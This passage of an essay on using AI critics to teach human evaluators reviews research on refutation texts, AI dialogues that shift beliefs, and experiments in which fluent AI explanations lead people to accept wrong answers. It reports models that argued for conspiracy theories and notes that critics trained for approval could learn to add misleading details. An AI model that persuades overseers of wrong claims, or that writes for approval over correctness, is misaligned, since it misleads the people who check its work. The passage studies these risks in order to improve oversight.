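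Suppose that a funder receives 200 novel proposals, of which 60 are rigorous, and 200 others, of which 100 are rigorous. It pays for every proposal that is novel or rigorous. Among the funded projects, 30% of the novel ones and all of the others are rigorous, and an AI system reports that novel research tends to be less rigorous. The critic replies in three steps:

1. The funder paid for any proposal that was novel or rigorous.
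2. Such a rule makes the two qualities look opposed among funded projects, even if they are unrelated.
3. The gap in the report therefore comes from the rule, and novelty and rigour are unrelated.

The first two steps are true and the third is false. Among all 400 proposals, 30% of the novel ones are rigorous, compared with 50% of the others, so the gap is real but smaller than reported. An official who approves each step in turn may mistake the third for a restatement of the second. The second shows only that the rule would create a gap by itself, while the third is true only if the rule created the whole gap. Each step is easy to hold in mind, but she has to compare them to find the error, as with the scattered bugs that Baum and colleagues planted. Splitting a critique into small pieces may also deprive people of context. Rahman and colleagues found the fewest later bugs in changes of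 around ten files, and suggest that reviewers of very small changes may see too little of the surrounding code.

The critic could reply that the official does not have to remember everything, because a table of all 400 proposals would keep the four groups in view while she compares them. *Research Based Principles for Designing Multimedia Instruction* (Mayer, 2023) summarises 13 experiments in which people who learned from words and pictures did better on transfer tests than people who had only words, with a median advantage of 1.35 SD. Mayer's own group ran the experiments, and the lessons covered topics such as how a tyre pump works, so a critic should not count on an effect that large. Checklists can also reduce how much she has to remember. The research magazine Horizons reports on a University of Zurich study in which checklists made the search for bugs more efficient.

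She could also write down the result of each step and review the results together at the end, but this works only if she records the conditions too. "The rule explains the gap" is shorter than "the rule would create a gap even if there were none", but it omits the condition she needs. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns that even experienced researchers can lose track of which statements in a long exchange came from evidence and which began as an AI system's suggestions. Notes that record only conclusions would make that worse.

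The content of a diagram also matters. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three summaries of an agent's work with another 12 people. Participants found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the process and the most with a summary organised around the task's requirements. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had followed a "reasonable" process. A later design, which listed the requirements and the agent's assumptions, helped people find errors faster but did not make their final verdicts meaningfully more accurate, and people who missed an error were more confident than before. These comparisons are tentative, with only 12 people in each study, but they suggest that the official would do better with the table of proposals than with a flowchart of the critic's three steps, in which every step would look reasonable.

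## Changing the mind of an evaluator who is confident and wrong

An evaluator can hold every part of a critique in mind and still reject it because it contradicts something she is sure of. The official at the research funder may be sure that funded projects are the right guide to how research works. The fourth premise of the argument for teaching critics is that an evaluator will give up such a belief when it conflicts with what the critic teaches.

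### Why a mistake is harder to fix than a gap

Prior knowledge usually helps people learn because it gives them something to connect new ideas to. But wrong knowledge can be worse than none, as de Bruin argues in *Debunking myths in medical education* (2019). An official with no view about funded projects only has to learn the new idea, while one who is sure of the wrong view also has to notice the conflict and decide that she is the one who is mistaken.

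*Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology* (Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues, 2020) compared how often 161 medical students corrected mistakes they had been confident about and mistakes they had been unsure about. The students answered four questions about blood flow, chose a reason for each answer and rated how sure they were. They then read a text explaining the right answers and took a second test with similar questions. Depending on the text, they corrected 61% to 66% of the wrong answers they had been unsure about, but only 36% to 40% of those they had been confident about. Confident mistakes may have been more common on harder questions, so confidence may not explain the whole difference.

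### What has to change

The best-known model of conceptual change, or replacing a mistaken way of thinking, comes from a 1982 paper by Posner and colleagues. Yazbec, Borovsky and Kaschak (2019) summarise its conditions in *Examining the impact of text style and epistemic beliefs on conceptual change*. The learner has to become dissatisfied with the old idea, and the new one has to be intelligible, plausible and fruitful (helpful in explaining things).

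The official could meet three of these conditions fairly easily. The idea that selection can create a correlation is intelligible to anyone who understands percentages. It is plausible to someone who has seen the funding rule at work, and it is fruitful because it also explains why a publisher's famous authors seem to write badly. Dissatisfaction is harder because she has never seen her old belief fail. She reads about funded projects all day and rarely thinks about the others. Seeing the gap disappear in the table of all 400 proposals might make her doubt that belief.

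The psychologist Michelene Chi, who also studied tutoring, has a different explanation for why some mistakes survive good teaching. Chi argues that people sort ideas into categories, and that when they put an idea in the wrong category, they form the wrong expectations about it. A student who thinks of heat as a substance can learn many facts about heat and fit them all to that belief. To understand heat, the student has to recategorize it as a process involving the motion of many particles.

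The official may have made a mistake of this sort. She treats the gap in rigour between novel and other projects as an effect of novelty, when it is a by-product of how the funder chose projects. If the critic tells her only about the funding rule, she may look for a way the rule makes innovative researchers careless. She would then accept the critic's fact without changing her mind about the report.

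Yazbec and colleagues also describe a rival view, in which people hold a loose collection of ideas instead of a theory they must reject. Some of those ideas are useful in the right context. For example, funded projects are the right ones to look at when the funder is deciding where to send its auditors, so a critic might do better to show the official where her belief applies than to tell her it is false.

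### Refutation texts

A refutation text states a common misconception, says it is wrong and explains the correct idea. One of Versteeg and colleagues' examples begins with the belief that blood slows down where a vessel narrows, as cars do where a road narrows. The text says this is wrong because blood can't be compressed, and explains that blood speeds up because the same volume has to pass through a smaller opening in the same time.

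A critique of the funder's report could follow the same pattern:

> Funded projects cannot show whether novelty harms rigour, although many funders think these projects show how research works because they were the best on offer. The funder paid for any proposal that was novel or rigorous, so the projects that weren't novel had to be rigorous, while the novel ones didn't. The novel projects would therefore be less rigorous on average, even if novelty and rigour were unrelated across all proposals. To find out whether they are related, you need the rejected proposals too.

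This critique differs from the explanatory one she might have read earlier mainly in its first two sentences, which name her belief and deny that it applies. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and Kucera, 2022) describes a theory that people cannot erase an idea from long-term memory. On this theory, a text can only bring the old idea to mind alongside the new one, so that the two compete and the new one may win. A text that never mentions the old idea may leave the reader unaware of any conflict.

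Refutation texts seem to help on average. Schroeder and Kucera combined 44 comparisons involving 3,869 people and found an advantage of 0.41 SD over other ways of teaching the same material, mostly ordinary texts. The advantage was 0.45 SD in journal articles but only 0.11 SD in dissertations and theses, which suggests that researchers published their better results. Adjusting for missing studies reduced the overall advantage to 0.28 SD.

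A larger review, *The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024), covered 76 studies with 10,265 people and included more unpublished work. It found that refutation texts strengthened accurate beliefs by 0.37 SD more than other texts did, with little sign of publication bias. They also weakened inaccurate beliefs by 0.38 SD more, though only ten studies measured this. Danielson and colleagues cite evidence that "backfire" effects, in which denying a mistake makes people cling to it, are rare and small.

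These gains are beyond those from an ordinary explanation, and the format adds only a sentence or two, so a critic should probably use it. But the results vary. By the larger of Danielson and colleagues' two estimates of how much studies differ, about one in eight studies would have a true effect below zero. In Versteeg and colleagues' experiment, half of the students read refutation texts and half read the same explanations without the refutation, and both groups' scores rose by about 23 percentage points. Yazbec and colleagues also found no direct advantage for refutation when 157 students read about ten topics, from the colours of stars to the gambler's fallacy.

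A change of belief also does not always change what people do. Ferrero, Konstantinidis and Vadillo (2020), in *An Attempt to Correct Erroneous Ideas Among Teacher Education Students*, gave 64 trainee teachers refutation texts about common myths in education. The trainees believed the myths less right after reading. Thirty days later, their belief had returned to about its original level, although it was still lower than for myths they had read nothing about. The texts did not clearly change whether they intended to use teaching methods based on the myths. For an evaluator, the gap between belief and action would matter more than the fading, because an evaluator has to act on the new belief when giving a verdict.

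### When confidence makes correction easier

In many experiments with general-knowledge questions, people who are told the right answer are more likely to remember it later if they had been sure of a wrong one. The usual explanation for this "hypercorrection effect", as Versteeg and colleagues describe it, is that people are surprised to be wrong and so pay closer attention.

Versteeg and colleagues expected the effect in their medical students but found the reverse, possibly because a wrong belief about blood flow has more support than a wrong quiz answer. Someone who learns that Canberra is the capital of Australia has little else to revise, whereas a student's belief that blood slows down fits with what they know about traffic.

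An evaluator's position differs from both, because nobody has told her that the critic is right. A learner taking a quiz accepts that the answer key is correct, and so is surprised by their own mistake. The official can instead explain her surprise by deciding that the critic is wrong, as critics sometimes are.

Suppose a critic objects to 80% of flawed reports and 20% of sound ones. If the official thinks a report is as likely to be flawed as not, an objection should raise her estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to 80%. If she is 95% sure that the report is sound, the same objection should raise it from 5% to only 17%:

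(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) ≈ 0.17

An answer key that was wrong once in 1,000 cases would take her from 5% to 98%. So a confident evaluator who dismisses an objection given without explanation may be reasoning correctly from what she believes, and the problem is that she is too confident. The critic's explanation has to give her evidence beyond the critic's word.

### Old ideas beneath new ones

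Even a successful correction may leave the old idea in place. In 2012, Shtulman and Valcarcel asked college students to judge scientific statements as quickly as they could. The students were slower and less accurate when science contradicted a common intuition, such as on the statement that the Earth revolves around the Sun, than when the two agreed, such as on the statement that the Moon revolves around the Earth. The students had known for years that the Earth revolves around the Sun, but the older idea still seemed to interfere.

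People can also hold conflicting beliefs without noticing. *Changing Pre-Service Teachers' Beliefs About Self-Regulated Learning* (Skopeliti, Kyriakopoulou and Androutsopoulou, 2025) found that many of 160 trainee teachers endorsed the idea that students should direct their own learning but also endorsed beliefs that conflict with it. Each trainee read one of four texts. The text that combined a refutation with an analogy reduced these inconsistencies the most.

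A critic could give the official an analogy too. On a street where restaurants survive if they have good food or a good view, every surviving restaurant with a bad view has good food, even though the view doesn't affect the cooking. This might also help her put the gap in the right category, since few people would think that a good view makes the food worse.

If old ideas persist, an evaluator could pass a test on selection effects in the morning and return to her old belief by the thirtieth report of the day. The risk is probably greatest when she is in a hurry. A developer would learn more by mixing a few reports with known flaws into her ordinary work than by testing her once right after the lesson.

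### AI conversations that changed firm beliefs

Refutation texts are the same for every reader, but an AI system can respond to each person's own reasons. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested this on people who believed conspiracy theories. Participants described their theory and the evidence that convinced them. Some then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds, while others talked to the model about something unrelated.

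Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs. The effect was still there when the researchers checked after ten days and again after two months. According to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's checked claims as true and none as false.

However, the data had problems. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* summarises a warning that the journal *Science* published in 2026. The researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and an error in merging code had added extra rows to the public dataset. That September, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data on 2,044 believers, which again showed a reduction of about 20%. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that his group had reproduced the results in two independent experiments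 (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Later work suggests that the content of the argument matters more than who seems to be making it. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes an experiment with nearly 1,000 people in which the conversations reduced belief whether or not participants thought they were talking to a human. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 US election. A conversation tailored to each person's claim reduced their confidence in it more than just stating that the claim was wrong, and confidence fell most among the firmest believers. By comparison, PsyPost's *Data from 28000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* reports an average effect size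 of only 0.16 across all kinds of attempts to reduce conspiracy beliefs.

This supports the fourth premise, because these people changed their minds even though nobody had given them an answer key. But a 20% reduction takes someone from 80 on a 100-point scale to 64, which is still on the side of the conspiracy theory. An evaluator who moved that far might express more doubt but give the same verdict.

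### Persuasion in both directions

A method that can move an evaluator off a wrong belief might also move her off a right one. Take the second funder, which chose 200 of its 400 proposals by lottery. The official correctly believes that its funded projects are a fair sample, and a mistaken critic writes:

> You cannot tell from the funded projects whether novelty harms rigour, even though many people think a lottery makes them a fair guide to research because it picks at random. The analysis leaves out the 200 proposals that lost, and leaving out rejected proposals can make two unrelated qualities look opposed among the rest. The gap in the report is therefore not evidence about research in general.

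This critique has the same three parts as the good one, and most of its sentences are true, but it wrongly applies a fact about samples selected for either of two qualities to a random sample. If the evaluator has only been told she was mistaken when she really was, she has had no practice in resisting a false refutation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both directions. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers randomly assigned them to an AI model that argued either for the theory or against it. Fact-checking rated about nine in ten of the theories as false. Belief changed by these amounts, on a scale from 0 to 100:

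| Model | Fall when it argued against the theory | Rise when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 12.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 12.9 | 11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to argue truthfully | 11.0 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.1 | 23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25.3 | 16.1 |
| Grok 4 | 18.5 | 20.9 |

Without the instruction to be truthful, neither side had a consistent advantage. In the first experiment, people even rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them. Belief in conspiracy theories the conversation had not covered also moved in the direction the model had argued. Costello, Pennycook and Rand found in 2024 that their conversations weakened unrelated conspiracy beliefs, which could mean that people had learned to reason better. The newer result makes a general shift in attitude an equally likely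 explanation.

The truth did have some advantages. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for one. In the fourth, arguments against the theories changed what people said they would post on social media much more than arguments for them did. Costello and colleagues suggest that people may be more careful about what they say in public, which is a reason to have evaluators sign and defend their verdicts.

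A correction also reversed the effect of the first experiment's misleading conversations. Participants learned that the model had deceived them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, ending below where it had started. But the researchers knew which side was right and told the participants, whereas an evaluator who hears from two rival critics in turn isn't told which one is right.

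Telling GPT-4o to argue truthfully cut its success in promoting conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, partly because it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory it was supposed to defend. The instruction barely changed its success in arguing against conspiracy theories. Without any such instruction, GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to persuade. Developers can therefore do a lot to stop a critic from misleading people deliberately. The instruction gives less protection against a critic that is sincerely mistaken, because it depends on the model recognising which claims are false. Even with the instruction, GPT-4o had some success in promoting the theories, because a model can mislead with true statements by leaving out their context, as the critique of the lottery does.

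These participants started out unsure, so the experiments don't show how easily an AI system could persuade someone to give up a correct belief they held firmly. Even accurate teaching may sometimes do this. In Versteeg and colleagues' refutation group, about a quarter of the answers that were right on the first test were wrong on the second, although some of the right answers had probably been lucky guesses.

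The consequences for a developer depend on how often the critic is right. Let A be the share of verdicts that evaluators get right by themselves and C the share that the critic gets right. If evaluators' mistakes are independent of the critic's, and the critic persuades a share p of those who disagree with it, whether it is right or wrong, the new share of correct verdicts is:

A + p(C − A)

Suppose evaluators are right 70% of the time and the critic persuades half of those who disagree with it. A critic that is right 90% of the time raises their accuracy to 80%, while one that is right 60% of the time lowers it to 65%. More persuasive writing only moves evaluators closer to the critic's accuracy. They can exceed both their original accuracy and the critic's only if true arguments persuade them more often than false ones. If the critic that is right 60% of the time persuaded half of those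 who disagreed when it was right, but only a fifth when it was wrong, the evaluators' accuracy would rise to about 73%.

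## Explanations that persuade without being correct

The fifth premise of the argument for teaching critics is that right and wrong explanations lead an evaluator to different verdicts. Several 2026 experiments tested a similar claim by showing people AI explanations of right and wrong answers, often on questions they could not settle themselves.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, or how convincing it seems, from its faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the way a model reached its answer. A critic can faithfully describe mistaken reasoning, so an evaluator also needs the explanation to be correct. Plausibility also depends on the reader. Technical terms in a medical explanation may convince a layperson, while a doctor notices the faulty reasoning.

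### What makes a bad explanation satisfying

People tend to mistake fluency, the ease with which they take in a text, for truth. In a 1999 experiment, the psychologists Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in different colours. People were somewhat more likely to call a statement true when the colour made it easy to read. Language models write fluently whether they are right or wrong, so an evaluator can't rely on clumsy writing as a sign of careless thinking.

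Irrelevant science can also make a bad explanation more satisfying. In 2008, Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people short explanations of psychological findings. Some explanations were good, and the bad ones only restated the finding. One bad explanation of the curse of knowledge said that people misjudge what others know because they have trouble judging what others know. The researchers added a remark about brain scans to some of the explanations without changing their logic. On average, people with no training in neuroscience rated the bad explanations as unsatisfying without the remark and slightly satisfying with it. Students taking a neuroscience course made the same mistake, but experts did not.

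Later studies replicated the result and changed its interpretation. In 2015, Diego Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that irrelevant neuroscience made both good and bad explanations more appealing, and that adding pictures of brains to the text had no further effect. In 2016, Emily Hopkins, Weisberg and Jordan Taylor found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences when they mentioned a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of biology, even when the added information was irrelevant.

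A critic could produce this effect without trying to deceive anyone. It might object that the funder's report covers only projects from the spring rounds, and add that reviewers' attention depends on the prefrontal cortex, which tires during long meetings. The added remark sounds like a reason to distrust the spring rounds, but it applies to the autumn reviewers too, so the official still doesn't know whether the spring and autumn rounds differ.

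Interesting but irrelevant material, which education researchers call "seductive details", can also make a lesson worse. A lesson on the funder's mistake might mention that Joseph Berkson, the statistician who described this kind of bias in hospital records, later disputed that smoking causes lung cancer. This is true and memorable, but it doesn't help the official judge a report. A 2020 meta-analysis by Narayankripa Sundararajan and Olusola Adesope, covering more than 7,000 learners, found that seductive details lowered learning by about 0.33 SD, nearly as much as tutoring raises it on average. A critic trained to win approval could therefore learn to add details that make its explanations more appealing but less useful.

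### Problems beyond the reader's skill

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested explanations on people who could understand the terms in a problem but usually could not solve it. The participants had finished high school, and the problems came from an entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Each participant judged eight answers by the model DeepSeek R1, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

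The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of five groups. The first group saw only the answer. The second also saw a one-sided explanation, which another model wrote when told to explain why the answer was correct. The third saw arguments for and against the answer. The fourth saw R1's raw reasoning trace (the text it generates before answering), and the fifth saw a summary of that trace.

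| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 |
| Raw reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 1.39 |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 1.44 |

The last column divides the first percentage by the second. If the ratio were 1, people would accept right and wrong answers equally often, so their acceptance would not indicate which answers were right.

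The one-sided explanation raised overall acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0%, but accuracy rose only from 53.8% to 58.3%. Arguments on both sides left acceptance at 57.3% and raised accuracy to 60.4%, the same accuracy as with the raw traces. Reading both sides seemed to make people more selective here, whereas in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues it seemed to make them more sceptical of right and wrong answers alike.

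In one example, R1 had correctly solved an integral, so the model arguing against the answer had no real error to report. It wrote that someone *could* misapply the symmetry rule or get a sign wrong. A reader who can't do the integral may notice that this objection lists possible mistakes without saying that R1 made one. A more capable critic might invent a specific error, and the reader would then lose this clue.

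In their abstract, Palod and colleagues are more negative about one-sided explanations than their results justify. They call these explanations and the reasoning traces persuasive but not informative, and say that only arguments on both sides improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3%. It was 43.9% for people who saw the one-sided explanation and 40.9% for those who saw both sides. For every 100 right and 100 wrong answers, people accepted about 14 more of the right ones and 4 more of the wrong ones with the one-sided explanation than with no explanation, so it was somewhat informative if the difference is real.

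The study is too small to show whether one-sided explanations make people more accurate than no explanation. The gain was 4.5 percentage points, but with about 200 judgements in each group, that is roughly one standard error and could easily be chance. The researchers did not test this difference, as they compared each kind of help only with arguments on both sides. In their statistical model, people who saw both sides judged more accurately than people who saw only the answer (p = 0.032). A simple comparison of the same two groups gives an advantage of 7.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.6 to 17.0. One-sided explanations led people to accept more wrong answers than arguments on both sides did (p = 0.017).

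Someone facing a deep flaw is most like the participants who said they could not solve a problem. On those problems, participants were right 46.7% of the time with the answer alone and 51.2% with a one-sided explanation, both close to the 50% expected from guessing. They were right 56.7% of the time with both sides and 58.9% with raw traces, but these groups were even smaller.

Participants were poor judges of the explanations. They called the one-sided explanation helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer 83% of the time, more often than any other kind, although a different model had written it afterwards. When they called a raw trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly; otherwise, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Some of this difference arose because wrong answers more often came with traces that people disliked. A critic that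 always wrote well would also remove this clue that an answer was wrong.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found stronger persuasion on questions of scientific reasoning. Assistants were very persuasive even when they argued for false claims. Feedback from outside the conversation made people warier of an assistant that kept misleading them, but after four errors in a row the assistant still persuaded them 61% of the time. Comparable studies usually find changes in agreement of around 10 percentage points, so this setting may have been unusually favourable to persuasion. People noticed that the assistant was unreliable but couldn't tell whether it was making mistakes or had been instructed to mislead them.

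### Better models and more convincing mistakes

Overall accuracy can hide whether an explanation helps people catch mistakes. If a model is right 90% of the time, someone who accepts everything it writes is also right 90% of the time. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this problem, which they call balanced verifiability. A judge first decides whether an answer is right without seeing the model's justification, and then a judge decides with the justification. The measure sorts the answers into four cells, according to whether the answer was right and whether the first verdict was right:

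- **False positive:** The answer is wrong, but the judge accepts it without the justification. A good justification would expose the error.
- **True negative:** The answer is wrong, and the judge rejects it without the justification. A good justification would not change the judge's mind.
- **False negative:** The answer is right, but the judge rejects it without the justification. A good justification would show that it is right.
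- **True positive:** The answer is right, and the judge accepts it without the justification. A good justification would leave this verdict alone as well.

If v is the share of correct verdicts in a cell once the judge has seen the justification, balanced verifiability is the plain average:

v_bal = ¼ (v_FP + v_TN + v_FN + v_TP)

A judge who accepts everything scores 0 in the first two cells and 1 in the others, which gives 0.5, the same as guessing. Perfect verdicts give 1.

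Zhu and colleagues compared seven models, with three smaller AI models as the judges. On most of their five tests, the more accurate models tended to score lower. The table compares a small model, OLMo2-7B, with a much stronger one, Grok-4, on a broad test of academic knowledge:

| | OLMo2-7B | Grok-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that were right | 56.3% | 71.6% |
| Correct verdicts, false-positive cell | 47.9% | 7.3% |
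| Correct verdicts, true-negative cell | 84.4% | 19.8% |
| Correct verdicts, false-negative cell | 40.5% | 89.9% |
| Correct verdicts, true-positive cell | 89.0% | 98.8% |
| Balanced verifiability | 0.654 | 0.539 |

Grok-4's justifications were excellent at convincing judges of right answers and nearly as good at convincing them of wrong ones. Judges who had correctly rejected a wrong answer shown alone accepted it about 80% of the time when it came with Grok-4's justification. The procedure may explain part of this reversal, because judges could reason in writing before judging an answer alone but not before judging one with a justification. But the procedure was the same for both models, so it alone does not explain the gap between them.

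Zhu and colleagues suspect that training on people's preferences makes wrong justifications more fluent and removes signs that they are wrong. On a test of school arithmetic, the share of correct verdicts in the false-positive cell fell from 71.7% to 60.2% for one small model after this stage of training. But stronger models could score lower even without writing more persuasively. They get the easy questions right, so their remaining mistakes are on hard questions, where a weak judge is likely to be wrong too. Errors in the answer key would also lower scores, because a judge who accepts a model's correct answer is marked wrong if the key is wrong.

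Some of the scores also rest on very few mistakes. Each test had 200 questions, and DeepSeek-V3 got only about three wrong on one of the mathematics tests. Grok-4's results in the table are more reliable because it gave about 57 wrong answers. The pattern also has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest balanced verifiability on that mathematics test, although it answered 90% of the questions correctly. Whether better writing or harder questions are responsible, an evaluator can expect a strong critic's mistakes to be harder to catch than a weak one's.

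The researchers also tried rewriting the justifications. Numbered steps, a professional tone and simpler wording had no consistent benefit, nor did making uncertain answers sound uncertain. Two methods worked better because they added information. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same question and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and notes in the text marked those it judged wrong. These methods raised balanced verifiability by up to 0.083 and 0.086, respectively. Comparing attempts didn't reliably help with factual questions, perhaps because a model can repeat the same false claim every time.

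In the part of the study with human judges, 19 university students assessed answers to competition-style mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time without justifications and 80.9% with them. Each figure comes from only about 150 judgements, and the paper reports no significance test, so the justifications may have made no difference. The students had to pass a mathematics test to take part, and most could evidently check the answers by themselves. The result suggests that explanations add little for people who already understand the work, but it is weaker evidence about people who don't.

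The AI judges' apparent gain on the same problems was much larger, from 55.0% without justifications to 84.8% with them, but they reached 85.0% without justifications when they could reason for themselves first. The researchers had also chosen the problems so that AI judges would misjudge about half of the answers shown without justifications.

### Where explanations helped people catch errors

A study of law-school admission questions points the other way. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave 80 students ten logic questions each, with answers by ChatGPT that were right on six and wrong on four. They measured how often students agreed with right answers, and how often they recovered from wrong ones by rejecting the AI's choice and picking the correct one. There were 20 students in each group:

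| What students saw with the AI's answer | Agreed when the AI was right | Recovered when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Explanation written by experts | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Explanation written by the AI | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students with the AI's explanations did better than the AI, which was right 60% of the time, so they could not have done this by deferring to it. The groups were small, with only 80 relevant judgements in each, and the paper gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for recovery from the AI's mistakes, so one of the two is probably a copying error. Still, a 20-point gain in recovery is too large to dismiss. Students were still far from reliable, because they failed to recover from more than half of the AI's mistakes.

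The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, where people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 people first answered alone, with 37.0% accuracy. Their accuracy rose to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after they saw an explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer, but rose when they saw the explanation. In another experiment with 100 people, those given written explanations recovered from only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, the lowest rate of any group with AI help, though the differences between groups were not significant.

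Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, ran a larger test with 320 people. Participants used a table of facts about a person to predict whether that person earned more than a certain amount, or whether a student would pass a course. All of them saw the AI's prediction, and most also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations had no significant effect on accuracy (p = 0.44), but they affected how often people followed the AI (p = 0.03).

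The neutral explanation increased reliance the most. The extremely persuasive one had less effect, perhaps because people distrusted its exaggerated language, and they took much longer to decide after reading it. Much of the added reliance was on wrong predictions, although the researchers had not planned that analysis. So a developer can't make a critic safe just by giving it a neutral tone.

### What may separate the cases

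The students with law-school questions could check an explanation against the text, because a logic question contains the whole argument. The facts in the table that Marusich and colleagues used don't determine whether a student passed. A reader can confirm that the table includes the study time and absences an explanation mentions, but this doesn't show that the prediction is right. Visual puzzles do contain their answers, but the reader has to translate the explanation's sentences into shapes. With the engineering problems, many readers lacked the skill to follow the steps.

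The explanations also differed in what they covered. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for a sentence or two about every answer option, including the ones it didn't choose. Students therefore probably saw a comparison instead of a case for one answer, and a weak remark about the correct option could have revealed the AI's mistake. The study by Palod and colleagues similarly presented arguments on both sides. Neither study isolates the cause, because the law-school study differed from the puzzle studies in its questions, models and explanations.

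*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) changed only the presentation, although its judges were AI models. The judges assessed restaurant recommendations that either met all of a customer's requirements or broke one. They could always see a review that revealed the problem. Some recommendations came with a detailed account of the checks behind them, including a false claim to have verified the requirement that the restaurant broke. With that review available, the judges still caught 99% to 100% of the bad recommendations.

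More detailed accounts made some judges reject more good recommendations. The most susceptible judge's rate of false rejections rose from 58% to 96%, while the rates of the two most advanced models hardly changed. Chen and colleagues use signal detection theory to describe this. A judge may catch more flaws because it has become better at telling good work from bad, or because it now needs less doubt to reject something. Likewise, an evaluator who starts accepting more of a critic's objections may have learned to recognise flaws, or may just have become easier to convince.

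### Confidence without information

The ratio in the results of Palod and colleagues is what statisticians call a likelihood ratio. For a critic's objection, it is the probability that the explanation convinces the evaluator if the flaw is real, divided by the probability that it convinces her if the flaw is not. It determines how much her being convinced should change a developer's opinion:

odds after she is convinced = odds before × likelihood ratio

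Take the critic that objects to 80% of flawed reports and 20% of sound ones. If half of 200 reports are flawed, it raises 100 objections, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. The table shows what happens when the official reads its explanations:

| Right objections that convince her | Wrong objections that convince her | Likelihood ratio | Objections she accepts | Share of those that are right |
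|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 | 50 | 80% |
| 90% | 90% | 1 | 90 | 80% |
| 90% | 45% | 2 | 81 | 89% |
| 60% | 15% | 4 | 51 | 94% |

Suppose the developer improves the critic's explanations, and the official moves from the first row to the second. She now accepts 90 of the 100 objections instead of 50, but the ones she accepts are no more likely to be right. She is no better at rejecting wrong objections either, since 8 of the 10 she rejects are right. The developer could have accepted all 100 without asking her, and each would have had the same 80% chance of being right.

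The official may not realise this. Suppose she believes that a right explanation is four times as likely to convince her as a wrong one, when in fact both are equally likely to. One convincing explanation then raises her odds that the flaw is real from 4:1 (80%) to 16:1 (94%). If the critic adds a second lesson and she treats it as new evidence of the same strength, she reaches 98%. The correct figure is still 80%. Under these conditions, more teaching makes her more confident without giving her any evidence about whether the flaw is real.

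The experiments don't show that the ratio is always 1. If the ratios that Palod and colleagues measured applied to critiques, one-sided explanations would raise the share of right objections among those the evaluator accepts from 80% to about 84%. Arguments on both sides would raise it to about 85%, but she would also reject about a third of the right objections. These gains are small for the time she would spend, and the uncertainty in the study is large enough that there may be no gain.

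Nobody in these experiments was taught an idea and then asked to judge new cases without help. Successful teaching could produce a much higher ratio. For example, an official judging the original report and the lottery has a ratio of 1 if they merely find the critic's argument persuasive, but accepts only the right objection if they understand it.

To raise the ratio of correct to incorrect objections that an evaluator accepts, a developer could train the critic with a reward when she accepts a correct objection and a penalty when she accepts an incorrect one. This works only where someone already knows which objections are correct, as with the bugs that McAleese and colleagues had contractors plant.

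## Testing whether an evaluator has understood

Only some evaluators will learn what a critic tries to teach them, so a developer has to decide whose verdicts to keep. The sixth premise of the argument for critics that teach is that someone can tell whether the teaching worked. The easiest method is to ask evaluators whether they understood, but people are poor judges of their own understanding.

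### How well people judge their own understanding

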